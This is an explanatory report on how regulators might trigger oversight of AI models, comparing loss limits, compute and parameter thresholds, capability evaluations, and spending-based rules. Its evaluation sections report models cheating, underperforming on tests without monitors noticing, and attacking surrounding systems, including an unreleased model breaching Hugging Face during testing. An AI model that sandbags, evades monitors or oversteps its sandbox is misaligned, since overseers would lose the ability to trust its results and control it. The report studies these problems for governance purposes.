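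A developer could deliberately raise a model's loss to make it look weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. If the model gives a token zero probability and that token appears in the test text, the loss is −ln 0, which is infinite, even though the model is almost as useful as before. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge subtler changes, such as a new training objective that doesn't aim at predicting the next token.

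Kaplan adds that a worse loss barely hurts a developer, because customers never see it. To make a finished model look worse on a general capability index, a developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a developer sabotages the result on known test text. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden.

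The companies' loss figures also use different units, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and so lowers the loss. The first Claude model, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If the trigger had been a loss of 0.70 on each company's own scale, Anthropic would have reached it more than three years before OpenAI.

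Much of this problem has a simple solution, which is to measure the loss per character on the same text:

loss per character = loss per token × tokens / characters

A company that splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token has a loss of 0.2 per character, and so does a company that splits it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.5 per token. Ivanov made a similar adjustment for his open-weight models. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could easily build a shared set of test text, and OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokens wouldn't be hard. The test text would have to be secret and new, or models might already have trained on it.

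Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on loss could also create an overhang, in which developers keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect the extra time to outweigh the faster catch-up later, and because developers could add limits on other kinds of progress.

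Kaplan is more worried about how developers would respond. If a limit stopped them from improving pretraining, they could apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper base model. He thinks this might be less safe, since heavy optimisation amplifies mistakes in how training rewards a model. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, making them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

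If developers did respond that way, parameter and compute thresholds would also become less reliable. A small base model with extensive later training would have few parameters and might use too little compute to cross a threshold, and its pretraining loss would stay within the limit.

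## Capability evaluations as triggers, and how the triggers compare

Parameter counts, training compute and pretraining loss all describe how a developer built a model. A regulator can also base the trigger on tests of what the finished model can do. Such a trigger keeps its meaning when training methods improve. However, the results come only after the model is built, good tests are expensive and soon out of date, and an unskilled tester can miss an ability the model has.

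AI companies have used capability evaluations as triggers in their own safety policies since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so weaknesses in the companies' methods are likely to appear in the law too.

### From a named ability to safeguards

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the process, which has five steps:

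1. Name the harmful ability. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.
2. Choose the tests. OpenAI ran automated benchmarks, some public and some private, and had security experts lead further assessments.
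3. Draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that refuses to attack a browser may still be able to, so OpenAI's published results show Astra with the access it offers for defensive security work, not with its ordinary settings.
4. Compare the results with the threshold. In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.
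5. Apply the safeguards that the level requires. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse more cyber requests, and added monitors that can stop it in the middle of a task.

OpenAI acted before the fourth step was finished, announcing in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level because early results were so strong. It confirmed the level on September 1 and released Astra two days later. By then, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The trigger delayed the release by some weeks and created a good deal of extra work for OpenAI, but didn't stop the release.

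### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when someone gives the model a better harness or more training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. A policy therefore needs a rule for repeating the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how one company's rule has changed. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of improvements made after pretraining. Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so twice the compute with a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. As an illustration, the current policy supposes that effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a fourfold rise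 takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

and the six-month limit comes first. Anthropic had previously repeated the assessment every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well.

Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In the policy's example of AI research doubling the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and a fourfold rise would take 3.8 months. A report every six months would then be too slow, and safety would depend on Anthropic noticing between reports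 that a model had changed enough to need its own analysis.

A company can re-test its own models, but nobody has to re-test an open-weight model from last year when a third party publishes a better harness for it.

### Tests that reach their ceiling

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

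METR has had the same problem with its time horizons. It has people complete each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(a − b × log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, σ is the S-shaped function from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a and b are fitted to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the t at which the probability is 50%, so log₂ t = a/b. If a model completes almost every task, the curve reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and the exact point depends on a few failures.

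Early in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR has since estimated, the interval spans about 13 months of progress. A regulator with a threshold of 24 hours could not have told from this estimate whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

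### METR's account of November 2026

METR responded with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

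Human trials of long tasks are difficult because someone has to spend days on each task, few people do, and some fail. Cotra notes that METR has to guess the human time more often for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress.

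Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the curve relating task length to difficulty is close to a straight line, so this matters less for today's leading models than for small ones with short horizons.

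The other difficulty is measuring judgment. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models have improved fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need human graders, who are slow and can disagree.

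Cyberattack capability is relatively easy to test because an attack either works or fails, but a trigger for autonomous AI research has to rely much more on opinion.

### Abilities that appear before or escape the test

A model may already be dangerous by the time it can be evaluated. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company wasn't monitoring the model because its estimate of the model's abilities was too low. The capability trigger failed because the safeguards depended on that estimate.

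OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring whenever it applies reinforcement learning to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes about 20% extra computation. It also built a test with traps that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

A model could also do badly on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI systems to read the model's written reasoning. They caught GPT-5 cheating many times, but helped METR conclude that it probably wasn't underperforming deliberately (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This method depends on models writing down what they are doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and can underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI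 found this by pushing Astra to evade the monitors, and hasn't reported Astra doing it unprompted. But the check METR used in 2025 is weaker now, and a dishonest developer could train a model to fail the tests.

### Who runs the tests

Developers mostly test their own models and interpret the results themselves. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide.

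Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for judgment this leaves. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR and relied on its investigation of Anthropic, but took no part in that investigation.

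That investigation is also the best example of what outside evaluators can and can't do. METR had deep access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

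Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out information important to judging the risk. Anthropic can therefore delay the review by interpreting the threshold in its own favor, although the trust that oversees the company can demand one at any time.

More outsiders now have access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups that will work inside the company. They depend on OpenAI for access, and METR also accepts free use of models from the companies it evaluates. Staff are also scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model long after release or skip it. Small open-weight models are probably the easiest to skip.

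A developer can allow for this uncertainty by acting early, as OpenAI did when it treated "cannot rule out" as reason enough to slow down. Anthropic's first policy went further and set a sixfold margin of effective compute between its models and the danger level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that margin gives almost ten months of warning. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That is a fair criticism of choosing six, but it seems a better reason to widen the margin than to have none.

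Even a sound evaluation result has no effect unless someone acts on it. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide measures while competitors carry on. A law could bind every developer, but legislators would have to define the dangerous capability in terms that hold up in court.

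### Six models under three triggers

The table applies a threshold of 30 billion total parameters, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the available test results to six models. For open-weight models whose developers haven't published the training compute, the estimate assumes 400 tokens of text per active parameter. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet assumes a cost of $30 million, with Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour running at 35% of peak speed.

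| Model | Over 30 billion parameters | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | No | Probably not (about 2 × 10²⁴) | Unclear, but a 35-billion-parameter sibling came close to leading models at finding software flaws |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes (about 744 billion, if it matches the first GLM-5) | Probably not (about 4 × 10²⁴) | Working attacks on six versions of Firefox |
| Kimi K3 | Yes (2.8 trillion) | Probably (about 3 × 10²⁵) | Never ran an attacker's code on ExploitBench, but finished a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts |
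| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably (size not public) | Probably (about 2 × 10²⁵) | Below the level at which Anthropic adds its stricter protections |
| Evo 2, large version | Yes (40 billion) | No (2 × 10²⁴) | Poor at predicting the viruses left out of its training data, until someone trains it further |
| Evo 2, small version | No (7 billion) | No (about 10²³) | Training data left out the same viruses |

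Probably none of the six models crossed 10²⁶ operations, the training-compute threshold in California and New York law. Kimi K3 would have needed to train on about 160 trillion tokens of text to cross it.

GLM-5.3 is the most worrying of the six, but it probably falls below the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Z.ai would have had to use more compute on later training than on pretraining to reach that threshold. The parameter threshold covers both GLM-5.3 and the much weaker GLM-5.2, because they have the same base model. Only tests distinguish the two. The conclusive tests began after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, when no regulator could recall it. Z.ai ran its own tests earlier, but they only delayed publication.

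None of the three triggers works well for Evo 2. The parameter threshold falls between two versions in the same model family, and tests at release would have missed an ability that further training has since partly restored.

The triggers also differ in practical ways:

| | Parameter count | Training compute | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is known | Before training | Before training, as an estimate | After training, and weeks later for expert tests |
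| Cost | Almost nothing | Low, mainly record-keeping | Low for automated tests, over $100,000 for the Firefox study |
| How to avoid it | Stay just under the number, prune, or train a smaller model on more text | Distil a stronger model, or rely on longer reasoning and tools | Test carelessly, or train the model to refuse or underperform |
| How fast it ages | About 1.5 to 2 years for most skills, if the first capable model has a trillion parameters | About 15 months for each tenfold margin below the first capable model | The named ability stays relevant, but the best models can outgrow a test within months |

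### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler's design, in which compute decides which models to test, seems affordable. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. If testing each one cost as much as the Firefox study, the total would be about $3 million for that one ability, far less than the cost of a single frontier training run. The supply of skilled evaluators is probably a tighter limit than money.

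The objection is that a model below the filter is never tested. Among the six models, a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would send Kimi K3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for testing and leave out GLM-5.3. Testing any model above either 10²⁵ FLOP or 30 billion total parameters would add GLM-5.3 and the large Evo 2 but still leave out Qwen3.6 27B. This rule uses parameter count better than Biden's order did, because here the count can only add models to those tested.

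Regulators could also test in two stages, as OpenAI does. Its *Preparedness Framework* provides for automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and for experts to examine fewer models in depth. A government institute could run the automated tests on every popular open-weight model, regardless of size. But the institute would learn about a model only after its publication, and public tests overstate small models' capabilities.

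### Using tests to move the compute threshold

In another design, regulators use test results to reset the compute threshold at regular intervals. They find the smallest training compute, C, among the models that have shown the dangerous ability. They then lower it to allow for progress before the next review:

new threshold = C / s^t

Here s is the yearly saving in compute, as before, and t is the number of years until the next review. If GLM-5.3 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and no other model with the ability took less, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²³ FLOP with a yearly review at the sixfold rate. California could use this rule in its yearly review of its frontier-model definition.

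A threshold that low would cover an ordinary model with only about 17 billion active parameters, along with hundreds of harmless models. The result is also sensitive to s, since a twofold yearly saving gives 2 × 10²⁴ and a 20-fold saving gives 2 × 10²³. C is probably too high, because evaluators rarely test small models and may not have found the model with the ability that took the least compute to train. The method works only if regulators keep testing models below the current threshold, and the developers of those models have no duty to cooperate.

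Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), doubt that updating compute thresholds can keep them useful. Even an expert regulator would be adjusting a number that tracks capability less and less closely as reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning matter more. They also think compute is becoming hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count compute used to write synthetic training text, or compute used in a training run that fails and restarts. States could decide differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

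### Regulating developers by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want a law to depend on capability tests either. They argue that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a main purpose of regulation is to find out. They also warn that a developer who comes under the law only after discovering a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

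One alternative is a law that applies to companies. The proposal's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal compares this to American banking law, where many duties depend on the size of the institution because banks' products change quickly and their mistakes can spread. Drug law regulates each product separately, which suits products that stay the same after they leave the factory.

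A covered company would report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its models, including unreleased ones, and would report major decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The law could also reach dangers that no model threshold covers, such as the theft of a secret training method.

A spending trigger can cover small models from large companies. Alibaba almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, so such a rule would cover Qwen3.6 27B if the law could reach Alibaba. American regulators would have trouble enforcing duties on a Chinese company that only publishes files. The rule would not cover Evo 2, because the sample definition includes only models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

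Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. They accept this, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate models behind the frontier.

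The compute trends strengthen that objection. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell sixfold a year, as the compute needed does, a capability that took $1 billion to develop would cost $200 million about 11 months later. Developers spending that amount would have no duties under the spending rule.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid trigger, under which a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations is regulated for all its work. That would address much of the problem that Kaplan's disclosure revealed, because if Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, its duties would extend to the many Claude models below it. The hybrid still depends on a definition of compute, though, and would not cover a company that reaches the frontier without any run above 10²⁶.

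Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if weak developers can build dangerous models. They think strict limits on who may own or use powerful models could become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.
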